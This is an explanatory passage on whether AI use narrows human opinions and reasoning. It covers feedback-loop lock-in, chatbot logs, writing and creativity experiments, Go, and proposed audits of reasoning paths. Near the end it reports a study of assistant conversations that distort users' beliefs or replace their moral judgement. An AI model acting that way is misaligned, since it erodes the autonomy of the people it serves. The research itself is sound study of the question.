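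Whether deliberation is a fair standard depends partly on why people change their minds in deliberative polls. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt assume that the changes come mainly from information, reflection and discussion. They also have to assume that another random sample would have changed its views in a similar way. Experts choose the briefing materials, and their selection cannot be perfectly neutral. If AI models learned from texts by similar experts, deliberation and AI might agree because they share a bias. The standard also draws on Western liberal democratic traditions, and all the data come from the United States. Polls also become outdated, and Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant information had changed since the last poll.

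A mismatch is also hard to interpret. An AI might move people away from the poll's result by telling them something important that the briefing materials omitted, or by giving them bad arguments. Kroner Dale and colleagues therefore do not aim for a perfect correlation, but they treat a zero or negative one as a reason to investigate.

The main comparison also uses average opinions, so it cannot detect a loss of diversity. But a smaller spread of opinions would not prove harm, since the deliberative polls also narrowed the spread after participants heard from people who disagreed with them.

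## What diversity measures have found in chat logs, writing and science

Researchers have used diversity measures to study messages to chatbots, stories and ideas written with AI, and scientific papers. In the chatbot study, Qiu and colleagues test what they call the lock-in hypothesis, that people and AI systems learn from each other in a loop until the population settles on false beliefs that are hard to change. They use a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of real conversations.

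### The feedback loop

As the previous section explained, people in the model count their own opinions twice, because they treat the answers of an AI that has learned from them as independent evidence. If the AI gives each of N − 1 people's beliefs a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, the threshold for lock-in is

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1

To see why, suppose one analyst's observation starts with one unit of weight. The AI takes in λ₁ of it, and each of the N − 1 people takes λ₂ of that from the AI. One trip around the loop therefore adds (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units to people's beliefs, and each further trip multiplies the amount added by the same factor.

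With 100 people and a trust of 0.09 in each direction, each repeat of an observation has 0.81 times the weight of the one before, so the observation never counts for more than about 5.3 times its original weight. New observations keep arriving, so the group eventually reaches the truth. With a trust of 0.11, the factor is 1.21 and the repeats grow. The twentieth repeat has about 45 times the weight of the original observation, so early errors outweigh any amount of later evidence.

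A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users won't necessarily exceed the threshold, because trust in each person usually falls as a group grows. Qiu and colleagues note that a poll of 5 million people may influence a reader less than a conversation with five friends. If the AI averaged its users' beliefs, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and lock-in would require λ₂ to be above 1, meaning that people would have to trust the AI more than their own evidence.

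In the simulation, 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played people with opinions taken from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. Another copy played an authority that read all the opinions and broadcast a summary, and the agents then revised their views. On all four topics, the agents converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic, their average started close to 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were around 0.9.

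Double-counting alone does not explain this shift, because a weighted average of opinions centred on 0.5 should stay near 0.5. The language models may have contributed to it, for example by giving popular views extra weight in their summaries. The agents also had instructions about how much to trust the authority and received no new evidence. The simulation therefore shows that such a loop can produce convergence, but not how likely this is among people.

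### A year of ChatGPT conversations

The real conversations came from WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT models through a separate website over about a year in 2023 and 2024. Qiu and colleagues removed 97,809 conversations that seemed to come from automated software. Their main measure, lineage diversity, treats closely related concepts as similar. They applied it to the "value-laden" concepts in users' messages, the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

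Qiu and colleagues first tested whether diversity fell over time. On the main measure, it fell significantly in messages to GPT-4 but rose significantly in messages to GPT-3.5, the less capable model. The GPT-3.5 trend changed direction on some other measures, and they call it highly ambiguous.

They then used a regression kink design to test whether the trend bent downward when the website switched to a newer version of a model. They fitted one curve to the diversity scores before each switch and another to the scores after it, and compared the slopes at the switching date. Most other possible causes, such as people's growing familiarity with chatbots, change gradually, so they should not bend the trend on a single day.

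The slope of the main measure turned down at all three switches with data. Other measures gave broadly similar results, except at the last GPT-3.5 switch, where the slope of one turned up and three others showed no significant change.

A third analysis followed individuals among the most active 1 per cent of users, allowing for trends over time, language and other differences between users. A person's messages became less diverse after version switches on all six variants of the diversity measure, but only two estimates were statistically significant. The estimate for the main measure had a p-value of 0.07.

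The two significant results had p-values of about 0.03, so neither would pass a strict correction for six tests, which requires a value below 0.008. The six estimates all point the same way, but they come from overlapping data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies. One of the significant results was a fall in entropy of 0.106 per switch, which is about a 10 per cent fall in the effective number of topics if Qiu and colleagues used natural logarithms.

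### Why messages are not beliefs

Even a clear fall in the diversity of messages would not show that beliefs had converged. Two people who ask a chatbot whether a congestion charge is fair mention the same concept, even if one supports the charge and the other opposes it. If more people began arguing about the same few issues, the concepts in their messages would become less diverse while disagreement grew.

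A change in tasks could also produce the pattern. Suppose 10 per cent of value-laden messages come from students writing the same ethics essay, and the rest are spread evenly over 50 other topics. The effective number of topics, by the order-2 formula 1/Σp², is about 38. If the students' share rises to 30 per cent near a deadline, the effective number falls to about 10, even though nobody has changed their mind.

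Following the same users removes the effect of newcomers, but those users may still start using the chatbot for different tasks. If a new version refuses fewer requests or handles longer documents better, people may use it for different work from the first day, which would change the trend. Users' later messages also respond to the chatbot's answers, so a version that gives narrower answers may get narrower follow-up questions.

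Even if new versions did narrow people's thinking, this would not prove there was a feedback loop. A loop requires each version to have been trained on data from users whom earlier versions had influenced, and the logs contain no record of what data OpenAI used for training. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why diversity fell. The logs also end in 2024, so they can't show how people write to newer models or after several more years of use.

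### Better writing that is more alike

An experiment can give everyone the same task, which removes one of the main problems with chat logs. In an early example, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024), Doshi and Hauser gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers rated these writers' stories as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, but the stories were more similar to one another. An article Doshi and Hauser co-wrote in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, describes the same pattern in other tasks, including caption contests.

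How the AI helps seems to matter. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) had 644 people write metaphors for four experiences, such as sitting through their most boring class, and explain each one. One group worked alone. A second group first saw five metaphors and explanations suggested by GPT-4o. A third group wrote their own metaphors and then saw five suggested explanations for each.

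The researchers measured how similar each metaphor's embedding was to the average embedding of all the other metaphors on the same subject in the same group. Higher similarity means less diversity.

| Writers | No AI | AI suggested metaphors | AI suggested only explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Among native speakers, AI-suggested metaphors raised similarity by 0.036, about one and a half times the gap between native and non-native speakers who worked alone. Help with explanations had no significant effect on the similarity of the metaphors. The gap was no longer detectable when AI suggested the metaphors, but the change in the gap was not itself significant. The experiment therefore does not establish that AI removed the non-native speakers' advantage in diversity.

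When Dong and Yakura analysed the metaphors together with their explanations, the third group's writing was also significantly more alike than that of people who worked alone. This group's ideas were about as varied as before, but a study that looked only at complete texts would have found a loss of diversity, so similar writing is weak evidence of similar thinking.

A separate panel of 351 people rated the metaphors from 0 to 100 without knowing who had used AI. AI suggestions raised the novelty and surprise ratings of native speakers' metaphors by 4.8 points, but had no significant effect on these ratings for non-native speakers' metaphors. Ratings for aptness and quality of explanation rose by 3 to 4 points in both groups. The gains in novelty were largest among the lowest-rated metaphors. An individual writer could therefore benefit from taking the AI's ideas even though the writers'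 ideas as a whole became less varied.

Dong and Yakura also asked three language models to write metaphors as if they had the participants' backgrounds. At normal settings, every simulated group's metaphors were less diverse than those of every human group, including the people who had received AI ideas. The best simulation reached about 75 per cent of the diversity of people working alone. Researchers who have no baseline from before people used AI therefore cannot safely create one by simulating participants. The preprint has not been peer reviewed and covers only one short writing task.

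### When everyone uses the same assistant

Some of the similarity may come from giving everyone ideas from the same source. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by generating 300 story plots with ten different AI personas. People who received these plots wrote stories as diverse as those written without AI.

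*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that using one shared assistant raises the quality of individual work and reduces effort, but diversity declines as more people adopt it. More varied assistants and closer interaction between person and AI help preserve diversity.

A simple calculation shows why a study with few AI users may underestimate the eventual loss. Suppose two texts have a similarity of 0.40 if both writers used the assistant and 0.30 otherwise. If a share s of people use it, the average similarity is

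0.30 + 0.10 × s²

When half the population uses the assistant, similarity is 0.325, a quarter of the way from 0.30 to 0.40. Raising the share of users from 80 to 100 per cent adds another 0.036, more than the 0.025 added by raising it from zero to 50 per cent. If texts by users also resembled those by non-users, for instance because non-users had read AI-assisted work, more of the increase would occur while few people used the assistant.

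### The Bocconi trial

Researchers at Bocconi University in Italy ran a trial there with OpenAI Economic Research to test whether teaching people to reason could broaden their ideas. OpenAI published its own account of the results in *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026).

More than 1,000 first-year students recommended ways to market their university's merchandise store. The researchers randomly assigned students, by class period, to get ChatGPT (GPT-4o), training in causal reasoning, both or neither. The training taught students to explain why a proposal might work or fail, using a game and examples unrelated to AI.

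Students with ChatGPT scored almost a point higher on a five-point scale. Their answers contained more ideas, had clearer logic and were more similar to three experts' recommendations. Training did not raise scores, but it led students to produce a wider range of ideas that differed more from their classmates' ideas. Students with both scored similarly to those with ChatGPT alone, and their ideas were as varied as those of students with training alone.

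The last result suggests that ChatGPT did not cancel the benefit of the training. It does not show whether ChatGPT alone narrowed students' ideas, because OpenAI does not report how varied those ideas were compared with the ideas of students who had neither ChatGPT nor the training. Students may have become more similar to the experts because they learned what makes a recommendation effective, or because they converged on standard marketing advice.

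The researchers randomised whole class periods, so the trial is probably less precise than one that randomised the same number of students individually. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the result. Its account reports no later test without ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether students' reasoning changed or only the answers they submitted.

### Similarity after the AI is removed

If AI makes people think more alike, some of the similarity should remain when they work without it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, tested this with 61 university students. On the first and seventh days, everyone did creative tasks without AI. On the five days between, 31 students used ChatGPT and the other 30 worked without it. In one task, students had three minutes to list unusual uses for an everyday object. They repeated this task with a new object in a survey a month later.

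| Day | Similarity in ChatGPT group | Similarity in control group |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no AI | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 2 to 6, average | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 7, no AI | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 30, no AI | 0.39 | 0.33 |

The ChatGPT group's ideas were rated higher during the five days of use, but most of this advantage was gone by day 7. Some of the similarity seemed to remain. The gap in similarity between the groups averaged about 0.13 while one group was using ChatGPT, and was 0.03 on day 7 and 0.06 on day 30.

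It is hard to explain why an effect of those five days would have grown after they ended. The object on day 30 may have produced a larger difference by chance, or students in the ChatGPT group may have kept using ChatGPT on their own. A second measure, the area each group's ideas covered on a two-dimensional map, showed no difference on day 7 but a large one on day 30.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues report that the similarity gap on day 30 was highly significant. But each group had only about 30 people, and each person's ideas appear in many of the pairs compared. A test that treats those pairs as independent will make the result look more certain than it is, so the result needs to be tested in a larger study.

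*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) also tested people without AI after they had used it. On average, people who had never had AI help produced more original ideas than those who had. Among people who had used an AI that taught them thinking strategies, ideas could remain similar to one another. This is plausible because people can apply a strategy to a new problem, while a use for a brick may not help them think of uses for a sponge.

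People who learn the same strategy from a teacher or textbook may also produce similar answers. To find out whether AI has a stronger effect, an experiment would need a group that learned from a human source, as well as one that received no help.

### The range of topics in science

Scientific papers cover a much longer period than these experiments. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) analysed 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Using a language model, they identified 310,957 papers (0.75 per cent) whose titles or abstracts indicated that the research had used AI.

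To measure the breadth of topics, Hao and colleagues converted each paper into an embedding, so that papers on related subjects were close together. They drew batches of AI and non-AI papers and measured the "knowledge extent" of each batch, roughly the diameter of the space it covered. The median extent was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers. It was also smaller for AI papers in all six fields and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields. AI papers were distributed less evenly across topics, as measured by entropy.

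The 4.63 per cent figure comes from comparing AI papers with other papers, so it does not show that science as a whole has narrowed by that amount. The AI papers may have added to the total range of topics even though they were more tightly clustered. Some of the clustering might also come from shared methods. Two papers about different diseases may have more similar embeddings if both abstracts discuss neural networks.

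Hao and colleagues found that the availability of data was a major factor in which topics attracted AI research. They also found that later papers citing the same AI paper cited each other 22 per cent less often than those citing the same non-AI paper, but covered a slightly wider range of topics, by 3.46 per cent. A single AI paper therefore did not lead to narrower research, even though AI papers as a group were more concentrated.

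Individual scientists seemed to benefit from using AI. AI users published about three times as many papers each year as non-users and received nearly five times as many citations. More productive scientists may have been quicker to adopt AI, so these differences don't measure AI's effect. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they say they cannot fully establish that AI caused it.

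The study is only indirect evidence about AI mediation. Most of its data come from before ChatGPT, and the AI methods it counts include older statistical techniques such as principal component analysis, which condenses many variables into a few. The study also misses scientists who used a chatbot to plan research or summarise the literature without mentioning it. Results for the period since 2023 were consistent with the earlier pattern, but they are preliminary.

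*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI tended to be more novel and to receive more citations. This is compatible with the narrower range that Hao and colleagues found, because papers can each combine ideas in a new way and still all be about the same few diseases.

Ghafouri (2025) argues in *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence* that AI makes knowledge within specialised fields more uniform, but that this uniformity may make it easier to combine with knowledge from other fields, provided people question and rework the AI's output. The paper is theoretical and does not measure whether the gain across fields is larger than the loss of variety within them.

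### Professional Go players

Professional Go is one case in which human decisions became better and more original after the arrival of strong AI. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, defeated the former world champion Lee Sedol, and other programs stronger than any human soon followed.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. They used another superhuman program, KataGo, to estimate the chance of winning after each player's move and after the program's own preferred move. The score for a decision was

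decision quality = 100 − (win chance after the AI's move − win chance after the player's move)

If the program's move would give a 55 per cent chance of winning and the player's move gives 52 per cent, the decision scores 97. The average score changed comparatively little over the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, then rose sharply.

Shin and colleagues measured each game's novelty by finding the first move that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game. The sooner that move came, the higher the game's novelty score. Novelty usually becomes harder to achieve as the record of past games grows, but the scores jumped after the superhuman programs appeared.

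Novel moves also improved. Before AlphaGo, they scored about 0.61 points lower on average than familiar ones. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by about 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11, which reduced the gap to 0.09. The study covered the first 60 moves of a game, of which each player makes 30. Gaining 0.6 points on each of those 30 moves would raise a player's chance of winning by roughly 18 percentage points against an opponent who had not improved.

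Players could have achieved some of this improvement by memorising the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues tested that explanation. Move quality still rose when they excluded the roughly 40 per cent of moves that matched KataGo's choice. It also rose in moves 21 to 50, by which point nearly every game had reached a sequence never seen before. Players' replies improved even right after an opponent departed from the program's preferred line. Memorisation may have contributed, but it can't explain the whole improvement.

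The study has no control group of professionals who couldn't learn from AI, so it attributes the change to AI based on timing, since the change was sharp and followed a long, fairly flat baseline. It also does not prove that novelty caused the improvement. The novelty score compares each game with past games, so it does not show how much today's players differ from one another. Players could all abandon old openings and still adopt similar new styles.

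Go is unusually easy to measure. Professionals' moves have been recorded for decades, which provides a baseline from long before superhuman AI. The same position presents the same problem in 1970 and 2020, and KataGo can score every move by one standard. Superhuman play also has a fairly exact start date. A transport analyst's memos have none of these advantages, because the questions change, most of her decisions leave no record, and no program can reliably score her judgement.

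Professional players study with AI but must play without it, which also gives them a reason to learn from it that many office workers lack. The analyst can keep her assistant open while she works, so she can produce a better memo without learning to write one herself.

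## Auditing the steps by which people reach a conclusion

A game of Go leaves a record of every move, but a finished memo shows little of how its author reached the conclusion. Suppose two transport analysts both recommend a congestion charge. One read the studies, weighed the burden on poor drivers against shorter journeys, and changed her mind twice. The other accepted her AI assistant's summary. An opinion survey would not reveal this difference, and neither would grading the memos if both were good. The difference would matter if the summary were wrong, or if a councillor asked the analysts to defend the charge.

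A reasoning-path audit would record the steps people take from a question to a conclusion and compare those steps over time. The audit is still a proposal, so it has no agreed tasks, scoring rules or typical scores. The closest established method is process tracing, in which psychologists use what people say, look at or do while making a decision to infer how they reached it.

### An audit of one analyst

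An audit could work as follows:

1. Set a task that takes a few hours and needs judgement, such as writing a recommendation from a folder of 20 documents.
2. Record the work. The analyst can think aloud while software logs her keystrokes, her drafts, the sources she opens and her chat with the assistant.
3. Divide the record into steps, such as opening a source, stating a reason or asking the assistant a question.
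4. Code the steps, which means assigning each one to a category from a fixed list.
5. Count the steps in each category.
6. Repeat the audit years later with a matched task, which has the same length and difficulty but a different subject.

Two tasks are rarely equally hard, so half the participants should do them in the opposite order. Participants can use the assistant throughout, because the audit is meant to measure their habits rather than their skill without AI.

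Here are invented results for the analyst, who had four hours each time.

| Measure | Year 0 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative policies considered | 4 | 5 |
| Sources opened | 12 | 6 |
| Claims checked against a source | 9 of 15 | 5 of 20 |
| Reasons of her own | 6 of 8 | 3 of 10 |
| First use of the assistant | minute 90 | minute 5 |

She now considers one more alternative and gives more reasons, but checks 25 per cent of her claims, down from 60 per cent. Combining these changes into one score would require deciding how many checked claims an extra alternative is worth, so it is better to report them separately.

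Fewer checks may also be sensible. If checking a claim takes two minutes and an uncaught error wastes an hour, checking saves time only when more than about 3 per cent of claims are wrong (2/60). As an assistant becomes more accurate, the error rate could fall below that. The audit should therefore also count the errors left in the memo.

Some of the measures affect each other. Suppose a reason counts as the analyst's own if she says or writes it before the assistant does. If she consults the assistant at minute 5, she has little time to think of reasons first, so this count would fall even if she could still have produced all ten. Researchers could ask her to list her reasons before the assistant becomes available, but then they would no longer be observing her habits.

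One analyst's counts are also noisy. If the number of sources varied from day to day according to a Poisson distribution, a fall from 12 to 6 would have a standard error of √(12 + 6), or about 4.2, and could easily be chance. With 100 analysts whose changes have an SD of 5 sources, the smallest detectable change in the average is 2.8 × 5/√100 = 1.4 sources.

Researchers would need a control group to attribute even a clear change in the average to AI. The assistant will also have changed by year 3, which may itself change how the analyst behaves. Giving her the same model in both rounds would remove that difference, but she might use an outdated assistant less than the one she has at work.

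### Thinking aloud

In a think-aloud study, people say whatever comes to mind while they solve a problem. Wurgaft, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scaling up the think-aloud method* that cognitive scientists largely abandoned the method because coding the transcripts by hand took so long. Classic studies often had only a few participants.

To automate the coding, they had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 7, 8 and 8, one solution is 8 ÷ 8 = 1, then 7 − 1 = 6, then 6 × 4 = 24. Speech-recognition software transcribed the recordings. A language model then turned each transcript into a graph whose points are the sets of numbers the player had left and whose lines are the operations the player tried. If a player first tried 8 + 8 and then abandoned that approach, their graph would have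 a dead end.

Two of the researchers also coded 50 attempts by hand, which took them an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes. At that pace, coding all 4,947 usable attempts would have taken 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded them all in under two hours for $74. All seven models that Wurgaft and colleagues tried agreed with the two humans less than the humans agreed with each other, though the best model came close.

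The graphs contain information that scores do not. Players tried more operations when they failed than when they succeeded, and they set an intermediate goal in only 9 per cent of attempts. Their sequences of two or three operations were also much more alike than those of a program that chose legal operations at random. Researchers could repeat this comparison over the years to see whether people's reasoning paths are converging, even if the share of problems they solve stays the same.

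Thinking aloud may affect performance. A control group of 60 people played silently and solved 53 per cent of the problems, while those who thought aloud solved 49 per cent of the same problems. This difference was not quite significant (p = 0.067), but the people who thought aloud were significantly slower, by about 7 seconds per problem. The same problems were hard for both groups, which suggests that speaking did not greatly change how people reasoned. Wurgaft and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 94 studies that found no evidence that thinking aloud changes behaviour.

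Many people don't manage to think aloud at all. Although the software prompted players who fell silent, 1,240 of the 6,400 attempts contained no relevant speech. If people became more or less willing to talk to a computer over the years, the usable attempts would come from a different mix of people.

A policy memo would be harder to code than arithmetic. Software can detect an impossible step in the Game of 24 because the set of legal steps is limited, but no such set exists for arguments about a congestion charge. Researchers are nonetheless finding further uses for spoken reasoning. For example, *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (2026) combines it with software that searches for models of how people think.

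### How far two coders agree

If two coders often disagree about whether the analyst checked a claim, a change in her count may say more about the coders than about her. The simplest measure is the percentage of steps on which they agree, but coders would agree on some steps by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders judge whether the analyst checked each of 100 claims. Both say yes to 20 and no to 65. The first coder alone says yes to 10, and the second alone says yes to 5. They agree on 85 per cent. The first says yes to 30 per cent in total and the second to 25 per cent, so by chance they would agree on 0.30 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.60 of the claims. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or about 0.63. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

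*Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026) reports kappas from 0.77 to 1.00 for two people who coded 162 student utterances. The kappa of 1.00 was for utterances in which students realised they had made an error. These made up 7 per cent of all utterances, so if the share was similar among the 162, that kappa is based on only about 11 such utterances.

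Errors in coding usually make a change look smaller. If a coder recognises 80 per cent of the claims the analyst checked but marks 10 per cent of the unchecked ones as checked, a true fall from 60 to 25 per cent appears as a fall from 52 to 27.5. If the coder became stricter between the two rounds, the measured change could be too large or too small. Researchers can avoid this second problem by keeping the records from year 0 and having the same people code both years together, in random order and without knowing which year each record comes from.

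### Language models as coders

Hiding the year does not help if the coder makes different errors on the two sets of records. A language model used as the coder might do this, because it may share the habits of style and judgement that the audit is meant to detect in people.

*Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compared a language model's versions of what a student would say next while working with a tutoring program to what real students had said. The paper's subtitle describes the model's versions as "overly coherent, verbose, and confident". Coding a transcript is a different task from writing one, but a model biased toward coherent reasoning might record steps that people never took.

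Suppose the analyst has picked up her assistant's confident way of citing studies, and the model treats a confident citation as a sign that she checked the source. In year 3, it marks 30 per cent of the unchecked claims as checked, up from 10 per cent in year 0. If the share of claims she checked actually fell from 60 to 25 per cent, the audit would show a fall from only 52 to 42.5 per cent. If the model were instead biased against polished prose, the audit could exaggerate the change or show one where none existed.

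High agreement between two language models would not rule this out, since both could have the same bias. People need to code a sample from each year, and researchers should compare the model's errors between years as well as its average accuracy. Human coders who use AI every day may be changing too, but they can check the logs for whether the analyst opened the source.

### Planting wrong answers

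Researchers can avoid much of this coding by having an AI give wrong answers on purpose and counting how often people accept them. Shaw and Nave did this in the three experiments described earlier. Their chatbot, based on GPT-4o, gave either the correct answer or the wrong one that comes to mind first, each with a short explanation. Each participant answered seven questions and opened the chatbot on just over half of them on average.

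| Condition | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per question | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Experiment 3, no reward | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Experiment 3, reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

These rates cover only the questions on which people opened the chatbot. The last column shows how well they distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. The difference between the two conditions in the second experiment was not statistically significant. In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. These participants rejected wrong advice about twice as often as the others. Because the same people received both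 the money and the feedback, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

Across the three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they followed it 73.2 per cent of the time. They rejected it and answered correctly in 19.7 per cent of cases, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly in the remaining 7.1 per cent. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

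Shaw and Nave count every wrong answer that people followed as cognitive surrender, but some of these people may have thought about the question and made the same mistake on their own. In the first experiment, participants without a chatbot answered 45.8 per cent of the questions correctly. Those with one answered 31.5 per cent correctly when it was wrong, which is 14.3 points lower. If the chatbot affected only the 52.8 per cent of questions on which people opened it, it lowered accuracy on those questions by 14.3/0.528, or about 27 points. That is a large effect, but much smaller than the 79.8 per cent follow rate. Asking people for an answer before they open the chatbot would show which of them gave up a correct one.

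Researchers could repeat such a test every year, but a rising follow rate would be ambiguous. The chatbot in these experiments was wrong about half the time. People who are used to a much more accurate assistant have good reason to check it less, and may bring that habit to the test. The difference between the follow rates for correct and incorrect advice is more informative, because it falls when people get worse at telling the two apart. Even so, the planted errors would have to be equally hard to spot each year.

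Shaw and Nave go further and propose that AI now works as a third system of thought, alongside intuition and deliberation. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports their view that AI influences today's decisions as much as the other two do. Their experiments used seven puzzles with a chatbot built into the page, which can't establish that AI has this much influence. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw himself calls the experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of everyday AI use.

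### Early and late access to AI

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI 2026, used a task closer to the analyst's work. It asked 393 people to imagine that they sat on a city council. A company that had contaminated the local water was offering a settlement if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents, some biased or irrelevant, and wrote an essay explaining whether to accept.

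Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes for the task. The researchers randomly gave them a GPT-4o chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to documents and judgements about whether a source was trustworthy, and lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors.

| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
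|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who got it late when they had 10 minutes, but worse ones when they had 30. This interaction between the chatbot's timing and the time available was highly significant, but no difference between essay scores with 30 minutes was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. With 10 minutes, early access was significantly better than late access, but not significantly better than no access.

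Among participants given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout remembered less about the documents, scoring 2.03 out of 7 compared with 2.99 for those without it, a significant difference. Participants rated their own critical thinking about the same regardless of their access to the chatbot.

Zhi and colleagues also measured myside bias, the tendency to give arguments for only one side, as the difference between the number of arguments for and against the settlement. Among participants given 30 minutes, the difference averaged 4.41 without the chatbot and 3.42 with late access, although both groups gave about five arguments. An essay with few arguments can't have a large difference, so the measure can make short essays look balanced. Dividing the average difference by the average number of arguments gives 0.86 with no access, 0.83 with early access and 0.65 with late access. By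 this ratio, the late-access group was more balanced than the group with no access, while the early-access group was only slightly more balanced.

Saved drafts show that, of the 48 people who had 30 minutes and got late access to the chatbot, 15 became more balanced after it appeared. Eight of those 15 had argued only against the settlement, then added an average of about two arguments in its favour that the chatbot had also given. Their finished essays would not show that they had first reached a view of their own.

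The logs also show that copying is a poor measure of influence. At most 15 per cent of participants in any group pasted text from the chatbot, but between 64 and 94 per cent of those with access to it wrote sentences that overlapped with its replies. Some of the overlap may be coincidence, because participants and the chatbot drew on the same seven documents. Among people without AI, those with 30 minutes gave 2.1 more arguments than those with 10. Among those who had the chatbot throughout, the extra time added only 0.07 arguments that the chatbot had not given.

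Zhi and colleagues used a language model to grade the essays and checked its grades against one researcher's for 100 of them. The two agreed on whether an argument was present 94.7 per cent of the time, but the average kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.76. These figures imply chance agreement of about 78 per cent, which is high because most essays contain only a few of the possible arguments.

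For the analyst's audit, these results support recording when she first consults the assistant, but consulting it earlier is not always a bad sign, since it may be a reasonable response to a tight deadline. The experiment covered only one session, so it can't show whether people who start with AI every day lose the ability to start without it.

### Classifying real conversations

Developers' logs cover far more people than any experiment and show what people do when nobody has set them a task. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

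Each conversation received a rating of none, mild, moderate or severe for "disempowerment potential", the risk that it would distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. For example, someone who occasionally asks for Claude's opinion on a moral question would count as mild, and someone who trusts only Claude's ethical guidance would count as severe.

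Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe forms of the other two were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. The rate of moderate or severe cases was about 8 per cent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and below 1 per cent in those about software development. The overall rate can therefore change when people use the assistant for different things, even if they defer to it no more than before.

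Signs of actual harm were less common. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief and acted on it. In 0.018 per cent, they had acted on Claude's advice, for instance by sending a message it had drafted, and seemed to regret it. Sharma and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds, since many people who regret following advice never return to say so.

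Even a few false alarms can distort rates this small. If the classifier wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05 per cent, about two-thirds of the reported 0.076 per cent. Sharma and colleagues found that over 95 per cent of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a loose standard, because a classifier that rated every harmless conversation as mild would meet it. An initial filter also missed about 10 per cent of the relevant conversations. The classifier was a Claude model judging conversations held mostly with other Claude models, so it might have overlooked faults it shared with them.

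Sharma and colleagues also looked for a trend in conversations that users chose to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, particularly after May 2025. They do not attribute the increase to any model, because the kind of people who submit ratings and users' trust in AI may also have changed. Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so satisfaction scores would be a poor way to detect the problem.

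The study does not measure reasoning skill. Sharma and colleagues say that losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars, does not necessarily disempower people. Most of the transport analyst's requests would probably count as harmless, even if she had stopped checking her sources. To detect that kind of change, a classifier would have to look for requests to verify a claim, objections to the assistant's answers, and signs that users had formed a view before asking.

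### Reasons people invent and thoughts they leave out

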